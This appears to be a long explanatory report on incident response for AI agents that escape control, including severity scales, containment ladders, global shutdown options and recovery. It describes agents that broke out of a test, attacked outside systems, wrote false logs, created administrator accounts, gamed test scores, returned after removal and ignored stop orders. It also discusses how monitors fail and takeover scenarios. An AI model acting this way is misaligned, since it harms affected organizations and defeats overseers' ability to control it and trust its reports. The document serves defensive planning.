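| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

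Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's main research model was unreleased and had reduced safeguards when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Prepare: expect agents to find the weak points

The agencies want developers to design security expecting that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Security teams have always expected some attackers to find flaws, but skilled attackers never reach many of the flaws in an internal test system. A developer that tests agents that can hack deliberately puts skilled attackers inside the system, often hundreds at a time.

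Suppose that a sandbox has one flaw and that each agent has only a 1 in 500 chance of finding it. If 1,200 agents work independently, about as many as exchanged messages in OpenAI's test, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91.

Making the flaw ten times harder to find still leaves a 21 percent chance that at least one agent finds it. The true figure could be lower, because copies of one model tend to try the same things and so are not fully independent. But if the agents can communicate, one discovery may be enough for all of them.

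Several of the agencies' technical controls limit what an agent gains from a discovery:

- Each agent gets access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires.
- Network traffic goes through a monitored gateway, where possible only to addresses on an approved list.
- Where possible, agents run on machines that serve for a single use, and communicate only through intended channels.
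- Staff look for places where an agent could leave itself a way back in, and for any route by which it could copy the model's weights or run the model unmonitored.

The agencies also recommend stating the limits of a task in the agent's instructions. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but OpenAI's agents had such instructions and many of them exceeded the limits anyway.

Developers should also write a control policy that sets out the intended response to each defined scenario, and build systems that enforce it automatically. For example, if an agent contacts an address that is not on the list of approved addresses, the gateway could drop the connection and suspend the agent without waiting for a person. Between the alert at OpenAI on July 19 and the start of the shutdown, agents read nearly three stored secrets a minute on average.

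### Scoring severity before anyone has agreed on a scale

Under the second practice, developers set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, run drills, and partner with independent auditors. They also open a channel through which outsiders can report an incident or send information about one. The agencies list severity scores among their areas for future work, so for now each developer has to invent its own scale. A simple one might look like this:

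| Score | How far the agent could reach | What it did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only its own sandbox | Tried to pass a limit and failed | Pause the agent and record a near-miss |
| 2 | Other internal systems | Got past a limit | Stop the whole test and call the incident lead |
| 3 | Outside systems or the model's weights | Hid its actions, ignored a stop order, or returned after removal | Stop everything that uses the model and warn anyone it may affect |

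The event's rating is the higher of its two scores, and staff can work out both on the first night, before they know what the damage will cost. The alert that OpenAI's staff traced on June 27 would have scored at least 2, because the agents were already moving around the internal network. That score would have ended the test two weeks before the break-in. If somebody had noticed when agents got back onto the internet on July 8, three days after OpenAI revoked their credentials, the score would have been 3.

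Johnson reports some disagreement about who the independent auditors should be. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established incident response firms. A developer could reasonably contract with both kinds of organization in advance. Incident response firms know how to get an intruder out of a network, while researchers who study agents are better placed to work out what 70,000 messages between agents were about.

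### Detect: watching the monitors

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers of the most advanced models rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor them during tests, because there is so much data. Johnson reads the October practices as a caution against depending on AI monitors alone, but the passage Johnson quotes makes a narrower recommendation. It recommends testing control measures with both people and AI systems, and using AI testers only where actions outside their task could not harm critical systems. The agencies also leave the question of how to test critical systems with AI to future work. They have reason to be careful, since OpenAI's agents broke out during a hacking test.

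A developer can validate a monitor by planting harmless imitations of bad behavior and counting how many it catches. This takes a large sample, because a monitor that catches all of 20 imitations could still miss as many as 14 percent of such events, at 95 percent confidence. If it catches all of 300, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent. The result covers only the kinds of behavior that the developer thought to plant.

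Defenders can interpret some warning signs without an AI system. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) is an alert about human attackers who use AI agents to break into more networks, faster. CISA found that these tools do not change the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. According to a summary in ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026), defenders should look for bursts of high-volume activity, disabled security tools, and outbound connections that a system does not normally make. An AI agent acting without human instructions would often produce the same signs.

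Securing a monitor means keeping the agents away from it and from its credentials, which OpenAI failed to do on July 19.

### Respond: evidence from an unreliable witness

In Hale's summary of the practices, responders collect and analyze evidence and "then" shut the activity down. Full analysis can take weeks, so responders should not wait for it to finish before shutting the activity down. They can often stop an agent and preserve evidence at the same time by freezing the virtual machine it runs on, which keeps a copy of the machine's memory. Deleting the machine would destroy that memory. If an agent is already active on somebody else's computers, responders should stop it first and accept some loss of evidence.

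Agents make evidence harder to keep and use. NIST and its partners note that agents are nondeterministic, so the same agent may act differently when given the same task again. Investigators therefore cannot count on reproducing an incident, and need the original prompts, tool outputs, written reasoning and exact model version. Discarding the single-use machines that the agencies recommend also destroys evidence, so logs have to be sent elsewhere while the agent is still running.

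An agent may also write false records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. The best protection is to record the same events in several places, including at least one that the agent cannot alter. If an agent's log lists 40 outbound connections but the gateway recorded 43, investigators should start with the three missing from the agent's log.

The security vendor Kovrr says that an agent often acts with valid credentials through interfaces it has permission to use, so a search for the usual traces of an intruder finds nothing. Kovrr also says there is no malware to remove and no hidden foothold to find. That may be true of an agent that misuses the access it was given, but it was not true of OpenAI's agents, which created 22 administrator accounts and left material that other agents later used. Responders should check both for misuse of existing access and for anything the agents left behind.

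Johnson reports that the agencies want developers to have a policy on when to take a model or a test offline. They also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. Their involvement matters more for the restart than for the pause, because waiting to reach an executive in the middle of the night gives the agent more time, whereas a restart can wait until someone has read the evidence.

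### Recover: why a quiet trial proves little

The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. After OpenAI's restart on July 7, agents were back on the internet within a day, which shows why developers need to do both.

Restarting with a few agents and watching them can easily miss a flaw in containment. If each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the flaw, as in the earlier example, a trial with ten agents would expose it only 2 percent of the time, while the full run of 1,200 would have a 91 percent chance of an escape. The developer would need about 70,000 agent runs without an escape to show by trials alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a full run had less than a 5 percent chance of one.

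Few developers could run that many trials, so they have to rely mainly on strengthening their safeguards. Removing a route is better than testing whether agents will find it. For example, OpenAI's agents could not have built a message board on the shared service if each had used a separate copy of it. A small trial can still catch gross errors, such as a gateway that someone forgot to switch back on.

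### Report, and the work still to do

The last three practices are about informing others. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which companies can easily confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a particular event has occurred. Telling competitors about a new escape technique therefore doesn't count as reporting an incident, and if a developer only reports it confidentially to an agency, other companies whose sandboxes have the same flaw get no warning. The practices create no duty to report, though some laws do.

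NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with over 400 participants, and in November it listed the work that should follow. This includes updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, exploring new resources for model developers, and doing more on monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing. Because this work is unfinished, developers who follow the October practices now will have to decide on many of the methods themselves.

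### What the largest developers have promised

The commitments by Google and Anthropic described earlier mostly help senior people decide, before any failure, whether a risk is acceptable. An engineer on the night shift would not learn from them whether to stop a run or whom to call outside the company.

OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm is closer to a response commitment. That is much better than letting a test continue for three weeks, but at the average pace of July 19, agents could read about 86 more secrets in half an hour. The pause should come before the check for a false alarm wherever pausing would cause little disruption, as is usually the case in a test.

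An outside organization would benefit most from a developer's commitment to warn it within a fixed time, even if the developer is still unsure what happened. The developer's past conduct is a weaker guide to how soon a warning will come. OpenAI notified Hugging Face quickly once it understood the attack, but was slow to disclose the German wiki incident.

### A worked plan for one developer

Suppose that the company that supplies the hospitals' agent employs 300 people. It trains its own agents, tests them and runs them for 40 customers. Its plan, invented here to put the ten practices together, has five roles, each with a named deputy:

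- **Duty responder:** watches the alerts and may pause any agent or test without permission.
- **Incident lead:** runs the response and may stop everything that uses the model.
- **Evidence keeper:** copies records before anyone changes them, and takes no part in the repairs.
- **Contact lead:** calls customers, outside victims and authorities from a printed list.
- **Restart executive:** decides when work resumes, and can't be someone whose product launch depends on the answer.

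A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A company of this size might do that only for the duty responder. The others would take turns on call and have to join by telephone within 15 minutes.

One morning a monitor flags that the hospitals' agent has created an administrator account in the supplier's own systems.

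| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6:10 | The duty responder orders the agent to pause. It keeps working. |
| 6:13 | The responder freezes the agent's machine and blocks its traffic at the gateway, using controls the agent cannot reach. |
| 6:15 | Because the agent ignored a stop order, the responder scores the event 3 and calls the incident lead. |
| 6:30 | The incident lead stops all internal runs of the same model. The contact lead begins calling the other customers, starting with those that can switch to manual work at once. |
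| 6:45 | The evidence keeper compares the agent's log with the gateway's and finds three connections that the agent did not record. |
| 7:00 | The contact lead telephones the hospitals. The agent may have sent their logins elsewhere, and only the hospitals can cancel them. |

The plan requires this last call within one hour, whatever the supplier knows by then, because the hospitals can cancel a login without knowing how the agent got out.

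During the rest of the first day, the team lists every account, file and scheduled task the agent created, and looks for anything it left for other agents. Engineers check every other copy of the model against a list the company keeps up to date. An outside response firm, already under contract, examines the gateway's records independently. By noon the hospitals get a second call, with a list of the records the agent changed. By evening the restart executive has a page stating what the team knows, what it suspects and what it has not yet looked at.

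| Who hears | When | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose systems the agent could reach | Within an hour | Which logins to cancel, what the agent could have changed, and a number that someone will answer |
| Other organizations the agent may have entered | Within an hour of the first evidence | Times, network addresses and any of their credentials that staff have found |
| Government | The same day, or sooner if a law requires it | What happened, whether it is still going on, and who else may be at risk |
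| Other developers | Once the affected parties are safe, and within a week | How the agent got out |
| The public | Within three days, with corrections later | What happened, who may be affected and what they should do |

Work on the model resumes only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The team can explain both how the agent got out and why it tried.
2. Records that the agent could not alter show no activity by it since the shutdown.
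3. The team has removed the route, and people who did not do the repair have failed to find another.
4. The monitors have caught a fresh set of planted events.
5. The restart executive has read the list of open questions and signed the decision.

The team may never meet the first condition, because researchers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. The plan therefore allows a more limited restart. Until someone finds the cause or replaces the model, the agent might have no login of its own and only suggest drug orders for a pharmacist to place.

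### Organizations that depend on someone else's agent

Hospitals can use only some of these practices. They cannot stop a supplier's training run and have no say in whether it restarts. The NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organization that uses advanced AI to adopt the practices when it announced them, but most are written for organizations that control the model or its test environment. Even in the reporting stage, the developer decides whom to tell. Parnes has good reason to complain that victims are left exposed.

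In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), security executives say that businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs. The executives sell alternatives to those safeguards, and they concede that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents may not apply broadly to businesses that do not test advanced hacking models. Their advice is still sound, because Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that attacked it, so no setting in a supplier's product could have protected it.

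An affected organization can start by listing every identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, as Saul recommends. These include service accounts, the keys programs use to call one another, and the tokens that let one program act for another. The hospitals should also record which systems trust each identity, since an agent with a login that has limited access may be able to obtain one with more. Saul would then map where the agent's data comes from and where it goes, and describe how the agent fails, including how a compromise might look like normal behavior. For example, a bed-assignment agent that has begun to move patients for the wrong reasons would still handle requests and reply politely.

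Credentials on the list should be easy to cancel. The security vendor Reco suggests revoking the agent's own credential first, which is usually the quickest and most precise step. If the agent connects through a plugin, staff can disable the plugin, although everyone else who uses it loses it too. Suspending a whole account comes last, and only if the organization can do without it. Reco warns that open sessions can survive an incomplete revocation, so someone has to check that the agent has lost access. Staff may also forget some credentials. Cloudflare's intruder used logins that staff had overlooked a month earlier. Short lifetimes help here, because a login that expires after an hour stops working even if nobody remembers to cancel it.

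Isolation is faster when someone has already authorized it. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA's alert on attackers' AI tools urges authorizing it in advance. An executive quoted by Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, says the FBI gives similar advice in Countershift, its six-step approach to such attacks. The hospitals could each keep one signed page that authorizes the senior pharmacist on duty to disconnect the agent at any hour, explains how to do it, and lists what else will stop.

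Small organizations will struggle to do this alone. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told Zurier that the person who gets an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Around-the-clock cover would take more than four full-time staff, and a rural hospital may have only a handful of IT people. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum, an executive at another vendor, want the federal government to fund shared monitoring for small operators, along with regional response teams. Their companies might benefit from the spending, but the staffing figures support the case for outside help.

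Customers can also write some of the supplier's duties into the contract. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, covers the responsibilities of AI providers and consumers as a separate topic in its incident response framework. The hospitals might require a phone call within an hour, copies of the agent's logs, and a contact who can answer technical questions at night. A victim with no contract can use only the reporting channels that the agencies want developers to open. It probably can't tell whose agents are in its network, so it should keep incident contacts for all the large developers and send each of them the times and network addresses it has recorded.

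The hospitals also need to work without the agent, and their paper drug charts are only as accurate as the last orders copied onto them. Kovrr expects restoring service after an agent incident to be simple compared with reversing what the agent wrote. Staff can list every change the agent made if it uses only its own account, never a nurse's. If the pharmacy also prints its current drug orders every hour, the wards start the morning with a list that the agent cannot edit. The 6 a.m. copy would predate the alert by ten minutes, but the agent may have started changing orders earlier, so the pharmacists should also keep copies from the previous few days.

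## How could a runaway system be contained, and at what cost?

The supplier's plan works only while the agent runs on machines the supplier can reach. Suppose one of the three connections missing from the agent's log carried a copy of the model to someone else's computers. Freezing the original would no longer end the incident, and someone would have to decide what else to switch off. Gruetzemacher has proposed a detailed scheme for making that decision, starting from the cause of the failure.

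### Accidents and adversaries

People can lose control by accident, without any AI system working against them, because they have come to depend too heavily on AI systems or because many systems interact faster than anyone can follow. In an adversarial loss of control, an advanced system intentionally undermines human control.

An accident might begin at a drug wholesaler where ten hospitals use agents to buy the same antibiotic. Each agent raises its order by half whenever it sees the stock fall. If they all do this once a minute, orders reach 58 times the normal level in ten minutes. The agents don't resist being stopped, so interrupting the ordering ends the problem.

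For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt a process automatically at a preset threshold and which people can quickly reset. A breaker that hands ordering back to pharmacists at three times the normal level would trip in the third minute. Gruetzemacher takes three existing safety mechanisms as models:

| Model | Trigger | Automatic action | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
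| US stock market halt | The S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading resumes by the clock, but a 20% fall ends it for the day |
| Power grid disconnection | The grid's frequency falls too far below 60 hertz, a sign that demand exceeds supply | Relays cut off blocks of customers | Operators reconnect them once supply recovers |
| Reactor "scram" | A reading such as pressure or power passes a safety limit | Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds | Staff find the cause before restarting |

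All three depend on a continuously measured number that nobody disputes. AI agents produce some numbers like that, such as the number of orders they place or accounts they create, but no instrument measures deception.

A reactor is a better model for AI agents than the stock market because its staff must find out why it shut down before they restart it. OpenAI skipped that step in July 2026. Gruetzemacher wants systems to restart in a diagnostic "safe mode" and stay in it until people have verified that the threat is gone.

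A breaker should also disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in if the power fails. But anyone who can damage such a breaker can switch off the service. Hospitals could accept that risk for a system that orders drugs, but not for one that runs ventilators.

An adversary can adapt to a circuit breaker, so for adversarial incidents Gruetzemacher recommends an escalation ladder, a planned sequence of increasingly severe measures. Each step needs approval at a higher level than the last, and responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the system can no longer act. Cold War strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling used such ladders partly to show resolve to an enemy, while Gruetzemacher uses one mainly to keep the response proportionate and control who can authorize it.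 Companies could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but a ladder needs authorization at the national security level.

Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework does not explain how to tell. OpenAI's agents broke in to raise their test scores, which makes the break-in look like an accident, but they also found a new way out after OpenAI closed the old one. A workable rule would be to trip the breaker first, then treat the system as an adversary if the activity returns by another route, whatever the system's goal.

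### What to switch off

Gruetzemacher's method of containment is to take away what an AI system needs to keep running. There are five kinds of infrastructure, listed roughly by how much harm a shutdown would do, starting with the least:

1. data centers
2. networks
3. autonomous robots
4. factories and other production
5. power generation and distribution

An advanced system would need all five to operate worldwide, though some of them may be enough for it to survive in one region. People still build and repair the machines that today's models run on, so shutting down robots and factories would do little to stop a present-day system quickly. Responders would therefore concentrate on data centers and networks.

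Three classes describe how much of this infrastructure the response disrupts.

| Class | Scale of the response | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing power | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, joint action by several countries |
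| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries, cutting links across borders | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher would allow each class of measure once the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the measure would do. As with the threshold for acting on an alarm, this comparison should count only the harm responders can still prevent, because a shutdown can't undo harm already done.

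Automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher makes a possible exception for breakers with extreme thresholds, in case people can no longer carry out the measures themselves. Otherwise Class 2 requires very high confidence that the threat is real, and Gruetzemacher admits that responders are unlikely to reach that confidence quickly.

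The choice of class also depends on how deeply the AI system is embedded in infrastructure. For adversaries, Gruetzemacher combines this factor with the system's capability, and for accidents, combines it with the speed of events and how tightly the systems depend on one another.

| | Barely embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable adversary | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of modest agents that copy themselves across many machines |
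| Highly capable adversary | A system that has just escaped and still depends on a few identifiable machines | A power-seeking system that has prepared for attempts to stop it |
| Slow accident | Weakened oversight, with an easy way back | Years of growing dependence, until people lose the skills to take over |
| Fast accident | A chain reaction among AI systems, like a stock market flash crash | Self-reinforcing behavior across several kinds of infrastructure |

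Circuit breakers suit fast accidents much better than slow ones in which the AI system has become deeply embedded. By then, tripping the breaker would shut off a system that people no longer knew how to work without.

### One incident up the ladder

Suppose the copy of the hospitals' agent is now running on machines rented from a cloud company and breaks into other organizations from there. Responders could go through five steps.

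| Step | What they switch off | Who is hurt | What would justify going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Class 0) | Every copy of the model that the supplier runs | 40 customers lose their agents, and the hospitals postpone routine operations | Records show a copy running at the cloud company |
| 2 (Class 0) | The data center where that copy runs | 3,000 businesses lose their websites and records, and one county's ambulance dispatchers fall back on radio | The same activity continues from other sites |
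| 3 (Class 1) | All large AI computing clusters in the country | Clinics that use AI to read scans, banks that use it to catch fraud, and everyone else who relies on AI services | Copies abroad are breaking into power and water companies, and the countries where they run can't stop them |
| 4 (Class 1) | International network links, and links between regions | Card payments and drug deliveries fail, and some people die because emergency calls do not get through | The system controls equipment that could kill on a vast scale, cutting the networks has not stopped it, and separate sources confirm both |
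| 5 (Class 2) | Electricity across whole regions | People on home ventilators die within hours; water, heat, food and medicine run short | There is no further step |

Only a near-certain and even worse outcome, such as permanent human disempowerment, could justify the fifth step. Justifying it would also require good evidence that the system depended on the power that would be cut. If the system had backup generators and the hospitals ran out of fuel first, the blackout would hurt people more than it hurt the system.

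The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 gives some idea of the harm the fourth step could cause. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). The faulty update crashed less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers, and the people repairing them still had a working internet.

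Working up the ladder one step at a time could be too slow. If the number of copies doubles every two hours and responders need six hours to confirm that each step has failed, one copy becomes 4,096 by the time they are ready for the fifth step. If they need only two hours per step, it becomes 16. Ordinary malware has already spread quickly with no intelligence of its own. Mirai, which hijacked internet-connected devices in 2016, infected more than 65,000 on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜.

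Responders can save time by preparing each step while they carry out the one before it. For example, the cloud companies could identify their AI clusters during step 2 and be ready to stop them if the activity continued elsewhere.

Gruetzemacher expects the jump from Class 0 to Class 1 to be abrupt, because a system that has outgrown one data center is unlikely to be in only two or three. Step 3 makes the jump less abrupt by shutting down only the specialized chips that large models need. Most hospital records would stay available because ordinary computing would keep running, but the step would miss any copies of the system small enough to run on ordinary machines.

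### Removing the system before reconnecting

Responders have to neutralize the system before they lift containment, because if a copy survives, they could face the same threat again after already enduring all the harm of the shutdown.

Containing a runaway system may be simple after an accident. For example, the wholesaler could remove the stock display that made the hospitals' agents outbid one another. But an adversarial system may try to deceive or persuade the people removing it, so they can't rely on what it tells them. The surest method Gruetzemacher describes is to leave some containment measures in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and network equipment. Governments would probably do this only after damage on a nearly existential scale.

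Each day of searching also prolongs the harm from containment. Suppose that splitting the country's networks costs $2 billion a day and that a relapse would cost $100 billion. Suppose also that the chance that a working copy remains starts at 50 percent and halves with each day of searching.

| Day of searching | Chance that a copy remains at the end of the day | Relapse cost avoided, on average, by that day's search |
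|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $25 billion |
| 2 | 12.5% | $12.5 billion |
| 3 | 6.25% | $6.25 billion |
| 4 | 3.1% | $3.1 billion |
| 5 | 1.6% | $1.6 billion |

On these figures, a fifth day of searching costs more than it saves, so responders should reconnect after four days, with a 3 percent chance that they have missed something. They should reconnect one region at a time and stay able to disconnect it again. If a relapse could cost much more than $100 billion, they should search longer.

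### Three measures with global reach

A system might spread around the world before anyone tries to contain it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. The study assumes that a catastrophe is imminent. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, so its conclusions do not apply to these less drastic responses.

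The first option is to send purpose-built AI tools after the rogue system. Vermeer considers "digital vermin," which would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needs, and "hunter/killer AI," which would find the system and delete it. Both would have to get into computers around the world and could disrupt those of people who had nothing to do with the incident.

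Nobody knows whether digital vermin could adapt fast enough to compete. A hunter/killer might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too. It would have an important advantage in computing power, because a government could give it whole data centers while the rogue system would have to steal what it used. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

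*Option control*, an essay on limiting what AI systems can do, argues that if only superintelligent agents can stop another one, the agents people use for protection could cooperate to take over, and that preventing them from cooperating would probably be difficult. Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's study, would save such tools for neutralization because they do not immediately cut off anything the rogue system depends on.

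The second option is to shut down the internet, to stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad.
- Authorities could disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its central servers, nine of them based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more tractable. But many other computers keep copies of the directory that would work for about a day, and an AI system could use the numbers directly.
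- Workers could disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest of these buildings and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but there are more than 1,000 such buildings, over 600 active or planned cables, and many satellite and private links besides.

Any of these measures would badly disrupt banking, public safety and the control of industrial equipment. Vermeer judges that interfering with routes or the directory might be feasible, at least for a while, but that thorough physical disconnection is not. A capable system might get around all three. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

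The third option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating a nuclear weapon above the atmosphere. The pulse induces high voltages in wires, which can destroy electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations.

Even then, the pulse might not disable the targeted data centers. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centers may be better shielded than most buildings. The power grid, which people depend on for water and medical care, is more exposed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and notes that if authorities know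 which data centers to target, they could cut the power instead.

Vermeer thinks that even using the three options together might fail. The better prospect is for countries to agree on local and national measures before a crisis, so that nobody has to attempt a global measure alone. Vermeer also thinks prevention should come first because there is no reliable last resort.

### What if the system is more capable than its planners?

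A critic can object that such planning is futile because a system more capable than its planners would foresee their measures and find a route they had not imagined, even if they had blocked 99 routes out of 100. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes an early argument for this view, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a superintelligent AI confined to a box and often persuaded the human guard to let it out. The guard sometimes won, but not reliably enough to make the box safe.

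Many runaway systems may be far less capable than this. RAND expects AI misbehavior to become an ordinary risk for businesses and governments, with consequences ranging from minor mistakes to physical damage. OpenAI's agents were skilled hackers, yet the company could stop them once it decided to. Gruetzemacher adds that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might try to take control even if its chances were poor. The first serious attempt might therefore come from a system that people can still beat.

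This is a good reason to plan for today's systems and their immediate successors, but it weakens as AI improves. It also doesn't answer the objection in the case the critic has in mind.

Even a very capable system may be vulnerable just after it escapes. It may depend on a few machines that responders can identify, and its developer may be the only organization that can see what is happening. Gruetzemacher argues that without major regulation, developers are the only ones likely to stop an adversarial incident while it is still in Class 0. Containment then depends on the developer recognizing the danger quickly, which OpenAI failed to do even with agents that were not trying to overthrow anyone.

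The most ambitious approach to containment is to base safeguards on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. In a summary of their 2025 RAND report, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose using the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They imagine an AI system that tries to intercept a message between two people. As they give the system more abilities, the defenders add layers of protection, such as keeping the encryption keys offline and shielding the equipment against radio signals.

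The last layer is a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message. The sender and receiver share the key in advance and use it only once. Suppose a grid operator uses one to send a four-letter shutdown order. There are 456,976 possible four-letter strings (26⁴), and for each one, exactly one key would have produced the coded message that the AI system sees. Every key was equally likely, so the coded message doesn't help the system work out the order, however intelligent it is.

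The pad offers no protection if someone shows it to the system. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that a system could get around technical safeguards through people, but argue that persuading them is uncertain and risks detection, especially if several people have to agree. If an AI system has a 20 percent chance of persuading any one official, and three must agree independently, its chance of persuading all three is 0.8 percent. But a single cause can defeat all the officials at once, as it can other safeguards. If the system also has a 5 percent chance of forging an emergency convincing enough to fool all three, its overall chance rises to about 5.8 percent.

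*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* is skeptical of the technical layers, because people have already beaten some of the safeguards that Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on. The Stuxnet malware, for instance, infected an Iranian nuclear facility whose control systems had no internet connection. This does not refute Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who want the layers to slow an attacker and make detection more likely so that people can respond, and who do not claim perfect protection.

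The essay's criticism about scale is harder to answer. A hostile system could attack through weapons, food, water, nuclear plants or self-driving cars, and protecting all of them could take years that people may not have. The system might also invent technologies that nobody has built defenses against. The essay still favors trying to protect these targets, partly because hardened infrastructure would also protect against people who misuse AI.

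Physical limits are more useful for protecting a few things than for making the whole world safe, and planners could start with the equipment needed for containment. Gruetzemacher suggests that power plants should keep physical shutdown controls that software alone can't override, and that restarting a plant should take two people. Robots could carry hardware that stops them unless a human-controlled facility regularly renews their permission to run. These measures would not defeat every superintelligent system, but they would stop a less capable one from disabling the switches that responders need.

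### Could agents take over the internet at all?

Some security experts think the most dramatic scenarios are barely possible. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. In it, he warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). He had in mind a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines under remote control, that might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

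Sabin (2026) interviewed several doubters for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and expensive, because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality.

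An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because hijacked devices do the work, but Rob T. Lee of SANS argues that a swarm of AI agents also needs models and a lot of computing power. A company that sells access to a model can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If the swarm uses a freely downloadable model instead, somebody has to pay for the computers. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

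Agents are harder to contain if they steal computing power, as OpenAI's agents could have done after they took control of one of its clusters. But they couldn't use just any hacked device. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada jointly acted against four botnets with more than 3 million devices, which 字母榜 describes as mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Such devices can flood a website with traffic, but they can't run a large AI model. A swarm of agents using such a model would still need powerful computers, many of them in data centers that responders could find and switch off.

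A swarm could also do great harm without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would have a global impact if they compromised only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti, which sells IT and security software, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Dhamani thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. For the hospitals, it could mean that their pharmacy software supplier has sent out a corrupted update. They would then need to disconnect that one program and use their paper drug charts.

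## What would recovery require?

After disconnecting the pharmacy program, the hospitals would have two kinds of harm to repair. The corrupted update may already have changed doses or deleted orders, and the disconnection itself would slow every prescription and force the hospitals to cancel some operations.

The response to a severe incident could itself do great damage. Gruetzemacher expects that if authorities cut networks for days, the supply chains that run on them could fail. Recovery could be hard even after a mild response. An agent might spread malware to thousands of companies before its developer terminates it, and each company would then have to clean its infected machines.

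Planners can prepare in more detail for the harm caused by containment than for the harm caused by the agent, because they choose the containment measures themselves. The hospitals can find out exactly which services stop when they cancel a runaway agent's logins, even though they can't know what the agent would change.

### The order of work

| Step | What staff do | What must exist beforehand |
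|---|---|---|
| Confirm containment | Check that nothing the system created is still running | Logs on separate machines, and a list of the accounts and programs that belong there |
| Rebuild | Reinstall from copies made before the system got in | Offline backups from several dates, spare computers, printed encryption keys |
| Restore services | Bring back each service after the ones it depends on | A map of dependencies, fuel, and power stations that can start without the grid |
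| Work without AI | Run the services by hand | Practiced staff, paper forms, stocks of food and medicine |
| Readmit AI | Let it advise first and act later | Test cases with known answers, and someone who can refuse |
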